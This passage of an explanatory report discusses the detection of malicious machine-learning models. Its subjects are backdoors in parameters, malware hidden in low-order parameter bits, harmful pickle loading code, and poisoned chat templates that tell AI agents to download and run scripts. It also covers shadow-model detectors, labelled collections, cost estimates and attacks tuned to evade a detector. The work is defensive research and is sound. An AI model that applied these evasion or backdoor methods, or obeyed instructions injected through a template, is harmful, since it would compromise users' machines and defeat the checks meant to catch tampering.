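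The effect of a single network parameter, such as −0.0078125, depends on the input it multiplies and on what later layers do with the result, and the same number could appear in any clean network. A backdoor may consist of small changes to thousands of parameters, none of them unusual. The attacker can also reorder the neurons, so that a signature made from one backdoored network fails to match an equivalent copy.

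Defenders can still recognize an exact copy of a known malicious model by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole file. But fine-tuning the model or changing even one parameter slightly gives the file a different hash.

Hidden payloads fall between the two cases. A payload has the same bytes as an ordinary program, so a scanner might have a signature for it. But Wickens and colleagues show how an attacker can store one byte of malware in the eight least significant bits of each 32-bit parameter. This leaves three bytes of ordinary data between consecutive bytes of malware, so a signature for consecutive bytes no longer matches. A defender who knew this layout could collect every fourth byte and scan the result, but the attacker can use fewer bits per parameter, write the payload backwards or split it among several layers.

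Many malware authors also hide their code by compressing or encrypting it, which makes the bytes look random and the instructions unreadable until the program runs. Bommarito measured this randomness on a scale from 0 to 8 and found that 36.9% of malicious files scored at least 7, compared with 1.4% of clean ones. High randomness is therefore a warning sign, but an unreliable one. Eljamal and Hendawi's detector wrongly flagged 14.24% of clean files that scored between 7 and 8, compared with 1.94% of clean files overall. A disguised program must restore its instructions in memory before it can run, so an analyst can run it on an isolated machine and read them there. Running a backdoored network reveals no hidden instructions, because the network does the same kind of arithmetic with or without the trigger.

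### Origin of the argument

It is unclear who first argued that malicious models are harder to detect than malware because models are far larger and there are far fewer known malicious examples. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a policy report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is a plausible source but does not compare the sizes of models and malware. Lohn argues that tampering is hard to detect in pretrained models because developers may not release the training data, or may release clean data for a model that they trained on something else. Lohn also saw a shortage of material for research on detection. The only competition Lohn found for detecting such attacks was TrojAI, which at the time used just the simplest image models, and the report urged American agencies to create more competitions and datasets.

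Later evidence supports both premises of the argument. Models other than adapters and very small networks are much larger than typical malware, and the labelled collections differ in size by factors of thousands or more. But these two facts alone do not determine how well a detector will work. Huster and colleagues' basic detector did well on the fine-tuned networks of TrojAI's round 11 with an average of 96 training models per architecture. It failed on two of the Trojan Detection Challenge's four tasks, which had 250 models each, all trained from scratch.

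## Why are so few malicious models known?

Researchers showed how to backdoor a neural network in 2017, so newness alone no longer explains the shortage of examples. Security companies keep finding malicious files that attackers have uploaded to model hubs, but the files found so far carry their harmful code outside the parameters, where a scanner can read it. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed case outside research of a backdoor in a model's parameters or of malware hidden in their bits. Either such attacks are rare or defenders don't recognise them, and nobody has published a survey that could show which.

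### How old the attacks are

Harmful loading code is the oldest of the three attacks. *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) credits Marco Slaviero with showing in 2011 that a pickle file could run arbitrary commands. Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign backdoor followed in 2017. According to Reese and colleagues, IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, announced the TrojAI programme in February 2019 and started it in 2020. In 2020, a method called StegoNet hid malware in a network's parameters, and *EvilModel* did the same in 2021.

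Antivirus companies have been collecting malware since the 1980s, but the files in EMBER2024, a large collection, came from little more than a year. Nine years would have been plenty of time to collect backdoored models if attackers had used them often and defenders had been able to recognise them.

A newer attack, on a language model's chat template, is another example. The template is a small program, usually included in the model's file, that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. An attacker can rewrite it to insert instructions the user never sees. Pillar Security (2025) demonstrated this in July 2025, and a researcher found it in real attacks 16 months later.

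| Attack | Demonstrated | Reported in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful loading code | 2011 | By 2024 |
| Backdoor in the parameters | 2017 | No confirmed case |
| Hidden payload in the parameters | 2020 | No confirmed case |
| Poisoned chat template | 2025 | November 2026 |

The only two attacks with confirmed cases put harmful instructions in a model's loading code or in its chat template, where an investigator can read them. The age of an attack technique does not predict whether cases of it have been found.

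### Attacks found in real use

The Next Web (2026) dates Hugging Face's awareness of malicious models to at least 2024, when the security companies JFrog and ReversingLabs found models with "hidden backdoors". Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes models with harmful loading code that opened a reverse shell, a connection through which a stranger can run commands on the victim's computer. The term "backdoors" is misleading here because the neural networks themselves had no trigger or hidden behaviour.

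ReversingLabs reported two such models in February 2025. Their makers had damaged the pickle files partway through, so Hugging Face's scanner stopped with an error and did not flag the dangerous functions. Python would still run those functions before reaching the damage. Judging by screenshots, the models had been online for more than eight months. It is unclear who made them. Karlo Zanki of ReversingLabs thought they looked like a test of a new technique, and there were signs that researchers had made them. JFrog's researchers replied that demonstrations usually do no harm, whereas these models gave an outsider real access. Other cases look more clearly criminal. Rapid7, another security company, found attackers using PyTorch model files on Hugging Face to install remote-control malware.

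Some published numbers are much larger. The Next Web reports that Protect AI, which scans models for Hugging Face, found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. Most of these are probably harmless. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) reports that about 98% of the files marked unsafe on Hugging Face are wrongly flagged, because scanners flag functions that have both harmless and harmful uses. If the same share applied to Protect AI's 51,700 models, only about 1,000 would be malicious. A podcast summary, TWiT's *Can You Trust Downloaded AI Models?* (2026), cites "hundreds of thousands" of such issues in a warning about backdoored language models. But Protect AI's scanner focuses on code that runs when a model is loaded, and the summary names no real case of a backdoor in a model's parameters.

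Sometimes the attacker doesn't alter a model. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (HiddenLayer, May 2026) reports a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model that came with a script for downloading password-stealing malware. *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (The Hacker News, 2026) says the repository had about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers may have inflated the count, and lists six more repositories with a similar script. Because the harm was in a separate script, these repositories provide no altered network for a detector to learn from.

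**Poisoned templates and attached malware.** The closest thing to a hidden payload in real use became public in November 2026. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models from two uploaders. All five were in GGUF, a format that people often use to run language models on their own computers. The models had 2,428 downloads, but despite the title, the number of victims is unknown because Hugging Face doesn't count how many people downloaded them.

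Two of the five files contained a program that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. The program was stored after the last parameter, in a part of the file that the software for running models never reads. Days after uploading the files, the attacker changed the files' chat templates so that the models' replies would include a request to run a command that unpacked the program. In the other three files, a trigger phrase made the template insert an instruction for AI agents to download and run a script.

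These attacks resemble hidden payloads and backdoors, but they left the parameters untouched, so the five models add nothing to the training set of a detector that looks for tampering in parameters. A simple rule can find bytes after the last parameter, and a person can read a template. Düzgün notes that earlier work on hiding malware in parameters, beginning with *EvilModel*, used test models in the laboratory.

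**Demonstrations.** So far, backdoors in the parameters of language models have come from researchers. In July 2026, the cybersecurity lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear fine-tuned a model to write code with a serious security flaw. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that she needed ten poisoned training examples, about an hour and less than $100. In November 2026, Microsoft showed that small edits to a trained model's parameters, without retraining, could make an AI agent run an attacker's command. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique. Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, thought preparation was sensible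 but that Microsoft's framing "gets ahead of the evidence".

### Other causes of the shortage

The main reason is probably that a backdoor in the parameters leaves investigators little to find. The reverse shells that ReversingLabs found contained an address to connect to, and the malware in the November files was an ordinary Windows program. Both would look suspicious even to an analyst who had never seen the attack before. A backdoored network contains no such clue, and even when the trigger appears, the user sees only a wrong answer or bad code, which clean models also produce.

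Routine scanning does little to find malicious models. Gilkarov and Dubin wrote in 2025 that Hugging Face's pickle and antivirus scans could not detect attacks on a model's parameters. A model with a backdoor in its parameters could therefore pass these scans and appear clean indefinitely.

Researchers also lack a shared collection of malicious models. In *Model X-Ray*, Gilkarov and Dubin (2024) needed models with malware hidden in their parameters, but wrote that "no public sources exist". They could get malware from MalwareBazaar, a public collection of malicious programs, but had to put it into models themselves, as most researchers in this field do.

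The situation has improved since then, but mainly for malicious code that runs when a model is loaded. Ohayon and colleagues released 727 hand-labelled pickle files from Hugging Face, 79 of them malicious. ReversingLabs and Düzgün published file fingerprints and other signs for recognising the malicious models they had found. There still appears to be no public collection of backdoored networks or hidden payloads from real attacks, as would be expected if nobody has confirmed such an attack. MITRE's ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, includes case studies but not the model files needed to train a detector.

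Samples can also disappear after someone finds them. Hugging Face disabled all five of the November repositories within days, which protects users but prevents other researchers from downloading the files. In *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, Cornelißen (2026) found an exact copy of one of them on another site, Ollama, where it was still available on 29 November. An archive like those kept for malware would let vetted researchers obtain such files after the public copies were removed.

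It is harder to tell how much a lack of reporting contributes. When Pillar Security warned Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models, about poisoned templates, both companies left it to users to vet the models they download. Laws on cyber incidents may require a company to report a breach that began with a malicious model, but they generally do not require it to share the file with researchers. Victims may also keep quiet out of embarrassment or fear of lawsuits. Security companies or independent researchers reported all the cases above. This could be because victims stay silent, because they never notice the attack, or because there are very few of them.

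Attackers also have easier ways to do harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Android RAT Uses Hugging Face to Host Malware* describes a campaign in which criminals used Hugging Face only to store malicious Android apps, uploading a new version about every 15 minutes to avoid detection. The campaign seems to have infected thousands of people. In late November 2026, JFrog uncovered another campaign, which used at least 3,501 Hugging Face pages to advertise fake tools for computer games. According to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, these pages led visitors to a site that persuaded them to install password-stealing malware.

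Neither campaign required any knowledge of neural networks. Paxton-Fear's experiment suggests that the cost of making a backdoor doesn't deter attackers, but a backdoor is only useful to an attacker if the victim chooses that particular model and gives it an input with the trigger, and something then acts on the output. A hidden payload needs an extraction program, and an attacker who can get a victim to run one could usually get them to run the malware directly. Harmful loading code needs none of these extra steps.

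This may be changing for backdoors. An AI agent with command-line access can execute harmful output immediately, without anyone copying it. The three November models with trigger phrases and Microsoft's demonstration targeted such agents. If few malicious models are known mainly because attackers have easier routes, the spread of agents should make real backdoors more common.

### Few attacks or few discoveries?

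A short list of known cases can mean that few attacks happen or that few are recognised. For chat templates, there is good evidence that attacks were rare. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson extracted the templates from the 156,838 GGUF models that Hugging Face listed in January 2026, inspected the roughly 50 that remained after removing duplicates, and found none that were malicious. Düzgün's scan in November found five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories, or about one in 650,000. Both researchers could examine nearly everything because they knew where to look and could read what they found.

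These scans could still miss malicious files. Hodgkinson downloaded only about the first 20 MB of each file, which is enough to read the template but not to find a program attached to the end of a multi-gigabyte file. The attacker who attached the Windows malware left the template alone at first, so such a scan would have found nothing wrong during those days. Scans for loading code can also miss malicious models, as they did with ReversingLabs' two models, which were online for eight months.

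No comparable survey exists for backdoors and hidden payloads in the parameters. Researchers could make one by testing a random sample of models from a hub with a detector whose error rates are known. If the detector catches every malicious model and finds none in a sample of n models, then with 95% confidence the share of malicious models on the hub is below about 3/n. (If the true share were 3/n, the chance of drawing n clean models would be about 5%.) If the detector catches only a fraction s of malicious models, the limit rises to 3/(ns).

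Suppose a detector that catches half of malicious models finds none in a sample of 10,000. The malicious share would then be below 0.06%, which still allows up to 1,800 malicious models on a hub with three million. Someone would also have to investigate every false alarm. The sample should over-represent popular models, since attackers want downloads and many models have few.

Nobody knows s for real attacks. Researchers can measure how often a detector catches the backdoors they make themselves, but an attacker may use a different method. A scanner that Microsoft released in February 2026 needs no malicious training examples because it searches a language model for memorised traces of a backdoor's trigger. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the scanner works best on backdoors that always produce the same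 output. If such a scanner found nothing, that would be fairly good evidence against backdoors of that type and weak evidence about others.

Microsoft recommends comparing fine-tuned models with their reference models because ordinary fine-tuning changes parameters broadly, while edits like those in its November demonstration make large changes in a few places. The company also found that AI agents could spot such edits, but Kirkwood pointed out that it had published no detection or false positive rates. The comparison would probably be less useful against a backdoor like Paxton-Fear's, which was introduced by fine-tuning.

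A positive result would be easier to interpret than a negative one. An investigator who recovered a trigger, showed that it reliably caused harmful behaviour, and found that the reference model did not react to it would have a strong case that someone had tampered with the model. Investigators of real breaches could also look for tampering. If an agent ran an attacker's command without an instruction in its input to do so, they could replay the same input with the original parameters. If the agent then did not run the command, the altered parameters would be the likely cause. One confirmed case would prove that the attack happens, but estimating how often would take many investigations.

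### Malicious models with clean labels

Unrecognised malicious models can also end up among the clean training examples, which researchers often take from public hubs. In *Model X-Ray*, Gilkarov and Dubin downloaded popular pretrained models and labelled them all clean. This is reasonable for well-known models from established developers, but riskier for a large random sample. If one model in 1,000 on a hub were malicious, a random sample of 1,000 would have a 63% chance of including at least one malicious model.

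A few wrong labels matter more when few malicious models are known. Suppose a defender has ten known malicious models and labels 1,000 models from a hub as clean, but ten of the hub models have the same kind of backdoor as the known ones. Half of the 20 backdoored models then have the wrong label, so a detector would be trained on contradictory labels for the same kind of backdoor. With 100 known malicious models, only 10 of the 110 backdoored models would have the wrong label.

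Malware researchers can reduce this problem by waiting before they label files clean, as Joyce and colleagues did, so that antivirus products can be updated to detect new malware. Waiting does not help with backdoors in parameters if nobody examines the parameters in the meantime. Using scanner warnings as labels for loading code would cause the opposite error, labelling clean files as malicious. If 98% of warnings are wrong, nearly all the "malicious" examples would be clean, so Ohayon and colleagues' hand-labelled files are valuable even though there are few of them.

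Wrong labels distort testing as well. If 5 of the 1,000 models labelled clean in a test set have backdoors, and a detector flags only those five, its measured false positive rate would be 0.5% even though it made no mistakes. A developer who raised the threshold to remove these apparent false alarms would make the detector miss real backdoors. It is safer to investigate the highest-scoring models labelled clean before changing the detector, starting with those that have a reference model for comparison.

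## Can defenders make their own malicious examples?

Defenders can make their own malicious examples, because anyone who can train a neural network can also put a backdoor in it. Researchers use the term "shadow models" for models that a defender trains as labelled examples. The defender knows which ones had poisoned training data, so their labels are far more reliable than those of models from a hub. Thousands of small shadow models take less than a day to train on one graphics card. Detectors trained on them have been nearly perfect at recognising similar attacks, but the examples cover only the attacks that the defender thought of.

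### Meta Neural Trojan Detection

The approach began with Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2019. To prepare for unknown attacks, they sampled the attacks for the training set at random from a broad distribution, a technique they called jumbo learning.

For images, each attack has five settings. A mask m marks the pixels that the trigger covers, with 1 for covered pixels and 0 for the rest. A pattern t gives the trigger's pixel values. The transparency α controls how much of the original image shows through. The last two settings are the label that the trigger should produce and the share of training examples to poison. The trigger turns an image x into

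x′ = (1 − m)x + m[(1 − α)t + αx].

A pixel keeps its value where m is 0 and becomes a mixture of the original and the trigger where m is 1. If the original brightness is 0.2, the trigger's is 1.0 and α is 0.75, the new brightness is 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4. Setting α to 0 produces an opaque patch like the yellow square on the stop signs. Setting m to 1 everywhere, with a high α, blends a faint pattern into the whole image.

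In one attack out of five, the defender's trigger covered the whole image. In the rest, it was a square of 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 pixels in a random place. The defender added the trigger and the false label to between 5% and 50% of the training examples. The same formula works for sound, where the mask selects a fraction of a second, and for electricity records, where it selects a few hours. For film reviews, the trigger was one or two random words.

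The defender then trains the shadow models. For each task, Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored models, plus 256 of each to check progress. They assumed the defender had little data, so they trained the shadow models on only 2% of the original training set and the attacker's models on 50%. As a result, the shadow models performed poorly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the clean shadow models were 39% accurate, compared with 61% for the attacker's clean models. Low accuracy is less of a problem here because the defender uses the shadow models only to learn how backdoored models differ from clean ones.

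The detector's features are a model's outputs on a small set of inputs, called queries. MNTD uses ten queries. A model with ten classes therefore gives 100 output probabilities, however many parameters it has. A small two-layer neural network turns these probabilities into a score.

Ordinary photographs would make poor queries because backdoored and clean models produce similar outputs for them. The queries therefore start as random noise, and training adjusts them together with the detector. Every step from a query's pixels to the detector's score is differentiable, so the defender can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the detector's errors and adjust the pixels to reduce those errors. Without this tuning, the AUC was as much as 0.3 lower. Tuning requires access to the shadow models' parameters, which the defender has. From a suspect model, the defender needs only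 the outputs for the ten finished queries, except in the film-review task, where the defender must also be able to bypass the word input and feed numbers directly into the next layer.

### Results on known and unknown attacks

Xu and colleagues tested the detector on 256 clean models for each task and 256 backdoored ones for each attack. They also built a one-class version, trained only on clean shadow models. It flagged any model that looked different from those.

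| Task | Trigger | AUC, trained on clean and backdoored models | AUC, trained on clean models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Patch | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Handwritten digits | Blended | 1.00 | 0.50 or less |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Patch | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Blended | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Spoken commands | Patch | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Spoken commands | Blended | 1.00 | 0.86 |
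| Electricity use | Patch | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Electricity use | Blended | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | Inserted words | 0.89 | 0.50 or less |

The full detector's average AUC was 0.97. The one-class version matched it on one electricity test but did no better than guessing on two others, and Xu and colleagues did not explain why. Homemade malicious examples clearly helped, even though none had exactly the same settings as an attack in the test set. The detector worked fairly well with only 128 shadow models of each class, though adding more improved its performance.

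These tests used the same general types of trigger as the training set. Other tests used attacks that the defender had left out:

- **New trigger shapes.** Hearts, diagonals, a watermark and other shapes changed many more pixels than the small squares in the training set. The AUC was at least 0.97 for digits and between 0.89 and 0.98 for CIFAR-10.
- **A different effect.** In training, a trigger always led to a single label. When the trigger instead moved every class to the next one, the AUC was at least 0.98 on all three tasks tested.
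- **Different ways of inserting the backdoor.** One attack computes a trigger from a finished model and then retrains the model to react to it. Another plants a backdoor that stays dormant until the user fine-tunes the model. The AUC was between 0.93 and 1.00 on the two image tasks.

Xu and colleagues also tested the detector on architectures missing from its training set. On a cat-versus-dog classification task, they trained it on five network designs and tested it on the sixth, holding out each design in turn. The AUC fell to between 0.81 and 0.90. More shadow models might have helped, since they had only 64 of each design. Each result also rests on just 32 test models.

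This is good evidence that a detector can generalise beyond the exact attacks in its training set. However, the new attacks all came from published research or from the experimenters themselves, and the new trigger shapes still fitted the training formula. Most of the networks were very small by current standards. Sun, Cong and colleagues later tested a version of MNTD on adapters for Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and it was 51% accurate, about the same as guessing. Their own method, described in the next part, scored 100% on the same test.

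An attacker with a copy of the detector can add its score to the training loss, so that the model learns to keep the backdoor while looking clean to the detector. This attack worked every time against the ordinary version of MNTD and barely affected the model's accuracy or the backdoor's success rate.

In response, Xu and colleagues gave the detector's network random parameters, kept them fixed and tuned only the queries. The defender can draw new random parameters for each batch of suspect models without training new shadow models. An attacker who knows the method but not the random numbers has to practise on a different detector. Against such attackers, the AUC averaged 0.89 across the nine tests and ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. Without an informed attacker, the randomised version averaged 0.96, so the protection reduced detection performance only slightly.

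### Adapters as cheap examples

The 4,096 shadow models in MNTD were small enough to train in 12 seconds each. Making thousands of complete language models is much harder, but LoRA adapters avoid much of the work. In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) built PADBench, a public collection of 13,300 adapters. Their listing includes 7,400 backdoored adapters and 5,900 clean ones.

Most combinations of base model, task, attack and adapter type had 250 clean and 250 backdoored adapters, trained on random subsets of a text dataset. For the backdoored adapters, 5% of the training examples were poisoned. Some triggers were rare strings such as "cf" or "tq", and others were a fixed sentence. Two subtler attacks had no fixed wording and instead rewrote the text, one with a particular sentence structure and the other in a biblical style. Depending on the dataset, the backdoor made the model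 give a false label, insult the user or produce toxic text.

The PEFTGuard detector examines an adapter's parameters without running the language model. It multiplies each adapter's pairs of small tables to recover the full-sized tables of changes, then stacks the results. Adapters for Llama-2-7B usually changed two tables in each of 32 layers, so the input is 64 tables of 4,096 by 4,096, more than a billion numbers. A convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters at every position, shrinks this input before ordinary layers classify it. The width of the small tables, called the rank, was 8 in the example at the start and 256 in most of PADBench. The rank doesn't affect the size of the multiplied tables, so one detector can handle adapters of different ranks.

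The detector was trained and validated on 80% of the adapters and tested on the other 20%. For Llama-2-7B, it was 98% to 100% accurate on every dataset and attack. It did equally well on six other language models when trained separately for each. A typical test set had 100 adapters, so even with a perfect score, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%.

The detector needed surprisingly few examples. It was 97% accurate with 100 training adapters and made no mistakes with 200, using another 40 for validation each time. It could learn from so few, despite the many parameters in each adapter, because the adapters all modify the same base model, so their changes are aligned, and because its convolutional filters have far fewer parameters than the input has values.

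Sun and colleagues trained a detector on ordinary LoRA adapters and tested it on four variants without retraining. It was at least 99% accurate on three of them: QLoRA, which stores the base model in fewer bits; LoRA+, which trains the two small tables at different speeds; and DoRA, which treats the size and direction of the changes separately. A detector trained on adapters of rank 256 was also at least 96% accurate on those of ranks 8 to 2,048.

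The detector failed on the fourth variant, AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank during training. Accuracy was 50% and the AUC was 0.000, which means that every backdoored adapter scored lower than every clean one. A detector trained on AdaLoRA adapters was 100% accurate on other AdaLoRA adapters, so the backdoored adapters did differ from the clean ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that the changing rank may leave a different pattern.

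Detectors transferred less reliably between attacks. Those trained on one attack usually did little better than guessing on another, but training on three attacks and averaging several detectors raised accuracy on the fourth to 90–95%.

A public collection also helps attackers, who can train their own copy of the detector and adjust a malicious adapter until the copy labels it clean. Sun and colleagues tried this against PEFTGuard, using a copy trained with the same data and settings. One set of small adjustments evaded PEFTGuard 65% of the time. The adapter's accuracy on ordinary film reviews did not change, and the backdoor still worked on 79% of inputs with the trigger. Larger adjustments evaded PEFTGuard every time but reduced the backdoor's success rate to 46%. Sun and colleagues consider this a major drawback for the attacker, but it may not be much of a deterrent, since a backdoor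 that works about half the time can still do serious harm.

### Collections of labelled models

Several groups have published their examples so that others don't have to train their own. *Odyssey* (2020) called the lack of a large collection a major bottleneck and introduced Odysseus, a collection of more than 3,000 clean and backdoored image models.

Clemens (2021), in *MLDS*, used much smaller networks in much larger numbers. The first two sets each contain 41,000 networks with 4,364 parameters, which imitate simple machines with eight inputs and eight outputs. The first set is clean, but the networks in the second have a backdoor that inverts the next three outputs after a secret sequence of three commands. A third set has 100,000 larger networks that imitate other machines and have no backdoors. More than 2,200 volunteers trained the networks on their home computers.

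The MLDS results suggest that more examples are not always enough. Clemens trained standard classifiers on 800 clean and 800 backdoored networks for each of five machines. The best classifier was at least 99% accurate on three machines, but 71% on the fourth and 55% on the fifth. The number of examples and the size of the networks were the same each time, so some backdoors must have been much harder for these classifiers to detect from the parameters.

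TrojAI, the American research programme, produced the most varied collection. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. They include image classifiers, object detectors, language models, game-playing agents and malware detectors. Only 194 models, about 1%, are large language models, but these take up a quarter of the collection's 3,259 GB. The organisers trained models from scratch where they could, because this made the examples more varied and detection harder. For large language models, they had to fine-tune existing models because training even the smaller ones from scratch took too much computation.

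They also released fewer training models in later rounds to encourage detectors that work with little data. In some cases, they released just one clean and one backdoored model.

The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, hosted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, had a dataset of over 6,000 networks, according to the conference abstract *The Trojan Detection Challenge*. Huster and colleagues report that, for the detection task, only the 1,000 training models have public labels.

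| Collection | Type of model | Number of models | Backdoored | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odysseus | Image classifiers | Over 3,000 | Not given | *Odyssey* |
| MLDS, first two sets | Tiny networks imitating simple machines | 82,000 | 41,000 | Clemens |
| TrojAI, all rounds | Many types | 19,264 | About half | Reese and colleagues |
| TrojAI, large language models only | Language models | 194 | Not given | Reese and colleagues |
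| Trojan Detection Challenge, labelled detection models | Image classifiers | 1,000 | 500 | Huster and colleagues |
| PADBench | LoRA and similar adapters | 13,300 | 7,400 | Sun and colleagues |

A detector can normally use only some of these examples. If it takes parameters directly as input, it needs examples with the same architecture, and usually the same task. That leaves 500 adapters in a typical PADBench setting and 250 networks in each task of the Trojan Detection Challenge.

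### What 1,000 examples would cost

A rough estimate shows which kinds of example a defender can afford. It assumes that renting a graphics processor (GPU) costs $2 an hour.

Xu and colleagues timed the making of a small digit classifier at about 12 seconds on a consumer graphics card. At that rate, 1,000 would take 3.3 hours and cost about $7. Making their full set of 4,096 and the detector took about 14 hours.

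For language models, training time depends on the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens in the text, D. For each token, the computer does about two arithmetic operations per parameter to run the model and about four more to work out how to change the parameters. Full fine-tuning therefore needs about 6 × N × D operations. Training an adapter needs about 4 × N × D, because the original parameters stay fixed and the computer can skip the two operations that calculate their changes.

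Suppose the base model has 7 billion parameters, the defender trains each malicious example on 10,000 texts of 300 tokens, and the GPU performs 10^14 operations per second. Training an adapter then takes 4 × 7 billion × 3 million = 8.4 × 10^16 operations, or 14 minutes of GPU time. Full fine-tuning takes 21 minutes. Training the model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens would take about 233,000 GPU-hours.

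| 1,000 examples of | GPU time for each | Total GPU-hours | Cost | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 12 seconds | 3.3 | $7 | 1 GB |
| Rank-8 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model | 14 minutes | 233 | $470 | 8 GB |
| 7-billion-parameter model, fully fine-tuned | 21 minutes | 350 | $700 | 14,000 GB |
| 7-billion-parameter model, trained from scratch | 233,000 hours | 233 million | $470 million | 14,000 GB |

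Adapters save about a third of the computation of full fine-tuning, and a larger share of the memory and storage. A common training method keeps about 16 bytes in memory for every parameter it changes, or 112 GB for a full model of this size, which is more than most GPUs hold. Training an adapter requires the 14 GB base model and a little extra memory, so one GPU is usually enough. The defender also stores the base model only once, and the detector reads a few megabytes for each example instead of 14 GB. PADBench's rank-256 adapters are 32 times larger than those in the table, but 1,000 of them would take up only about 270 GB.

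Making the models would take longer than this estimate. Katie Paxton-Fear's backdoored model took about an hour to make, several times the estimate, and some models turn out to be unusable. TrojAI left 28,235 models unreleased, more than it released, because they were either surplus or not accurate enough. The defender also has to check that each backdoor works.

The cost also grows with the number of tasks and base models a defender wants to cover, because MNTD needs new shadow models for every task and PEFTGuard needs a new detector for every input size. Making 240 adapters for each of 100 base models would take 5,600 GPU-hours and cost about $11,000, for one attack on one task. A model hub or a security company could afford this for many attacks, but an individual user probably couldn't.

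A defender could make full-sized examples with much less computation, though just as much storage, by editing a model's parameters directly. Reese and colleagues describe an attack of this kind that needs only 15 clean texts and their poisoned counterparts. In models of up to 6 billion parameters, it often succeeded on nearly 100% of inputs with the trigger. However, a detector trained only on edited models might not recognise a backdoor created by fine-tuning.

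### The defender's idea of an attack

A detector trained on shadow models learns to recognise whatever differences exist between the defender's malicious and clean models. Some of these differences may come from habits of the defender that no attacker shares.

In TrojAI's first round with large language models, the organisers fine-tuned models to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer". The models saw the phrase so often during training that they would complete it when given "mercury", which made the backdoors very easy to find. In a later round, the trigger was still a fixed phrase, but the response varied with the question. One backdoored model would answer correctly and then advertise a fictional product related to the topic. A detector that had learned to look for memorised responses in the first round would have been much less useful in the later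 one.

PADBench may have a similar weakness. Its backdoored AdaLoRA adapters produced the intended toxic output on only 11% of inputs with the trigger, yet a detector trained on such adapters identified all of them. The detector may have been detecting the effects of training on toxic text, whether or not the backdoor worked. Clean adapters trained on the same toxic text without a trigger would help test this.

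Much simpler detectors also often score perfectly on adapters that researchers made themselves. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, needed only 20 statistics per adapter, and *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) perfectly separated its own backdoored and clean adapters by the size of their weight changes. Backdoors in adapters may be this easy to detect, but the detectors could also have picked up another difference between the two groups, such as the text they were trained on.

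One remedy is to test a detector on malicious models that someone else made by another method. The Trojan Detection Challenge's *Final Round Dataset* did this with 1,000 digit classifiers, whose backdoors came from a method a winning team designed to evade detection. The organisers provided no training models because they wanted to see how well existing detectors worked on backdoors made this way.

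Another option is to broaden the training set. Xu and colleagues acknowledged that their formula doesn't cover every backdoor and proposed adding new types as they appear. By the estimate above, making 250 backdoored adapters with a new type of trigger for one base model would cost about $120, which is a small expense once somebody has described the attack. But defenders can't copy a method that an attacker has invented and kept secret.

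## What can a detector learn from a few dozen or a few hundred models?

Even defenders who make their own malicious examples tend to have only a few dozen or a few hundred per architecture. That can be enough if the detector works from a short description of each model instead of all its parameters. Detectors that use 1,000 selected parameters, a few statistics per layer or 20 numbers per adapter have scored almost perfectly on models made the same way as their training examples. Their results on other models vary much more.

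Cover's rule of two examples per adjustable number gives a rough idea of how much it helps to describe each model with fewer features. The adjustable numbers are one weight for each feature, plus the threshold.

| Description of each model | Features | Training models at which the chance of fitting random labels is even |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters of ResNet18 | 11 million | 22 million |
| 1,000 parameters | 1,000 | 2,002 |
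| 20 statistics | 20 | 42 |

A detector that uses 20 statistics and correctly labels 400 training models has almost certainly found a real difference between the clean and backdoored models, though it may not be the backdoor. A detector with 1,000 features could fit 400 models whatever their labels were, so only its results on new models show whether it works. If it also uses the labels to choose those features, it is even more flexible than the table suggests.

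### Choosing 1,000 parameters

Huster and colleagues tested a detector of the second kind on seven TrojAI rounds and two other collections. They trained a separate detector for each architecture, in five steps:

1. Subtract the reference model's parameters from each model's, if the models have a common reference.
2. Divide each table of parameters by its standard deviation.
3. Train a small classifier on each table alone, test it on training models set aside for the purpose, and keep the 25 tables that do best.
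4. Within those tables, keep the 1,000 parameters whose AUC is furthest from 0.5. An AUC of 0.1 is as useful as 0.9, because the detector can give that parameter a negative coefficient.
5. Train a logistic regression on the 1,000 parameters. It computes a weighted sum s of them and turns it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), that the model is malicious.

The third step is needed because tables differ enormously in size. A language model might have a table of 20 million numbers that represent its vocabulary and another of 64 numbers that rescale a layer's output. If the detector ranked all the parameters together, the huge table could fill most of the 1,000 places by chance, even if the small one were more informative.

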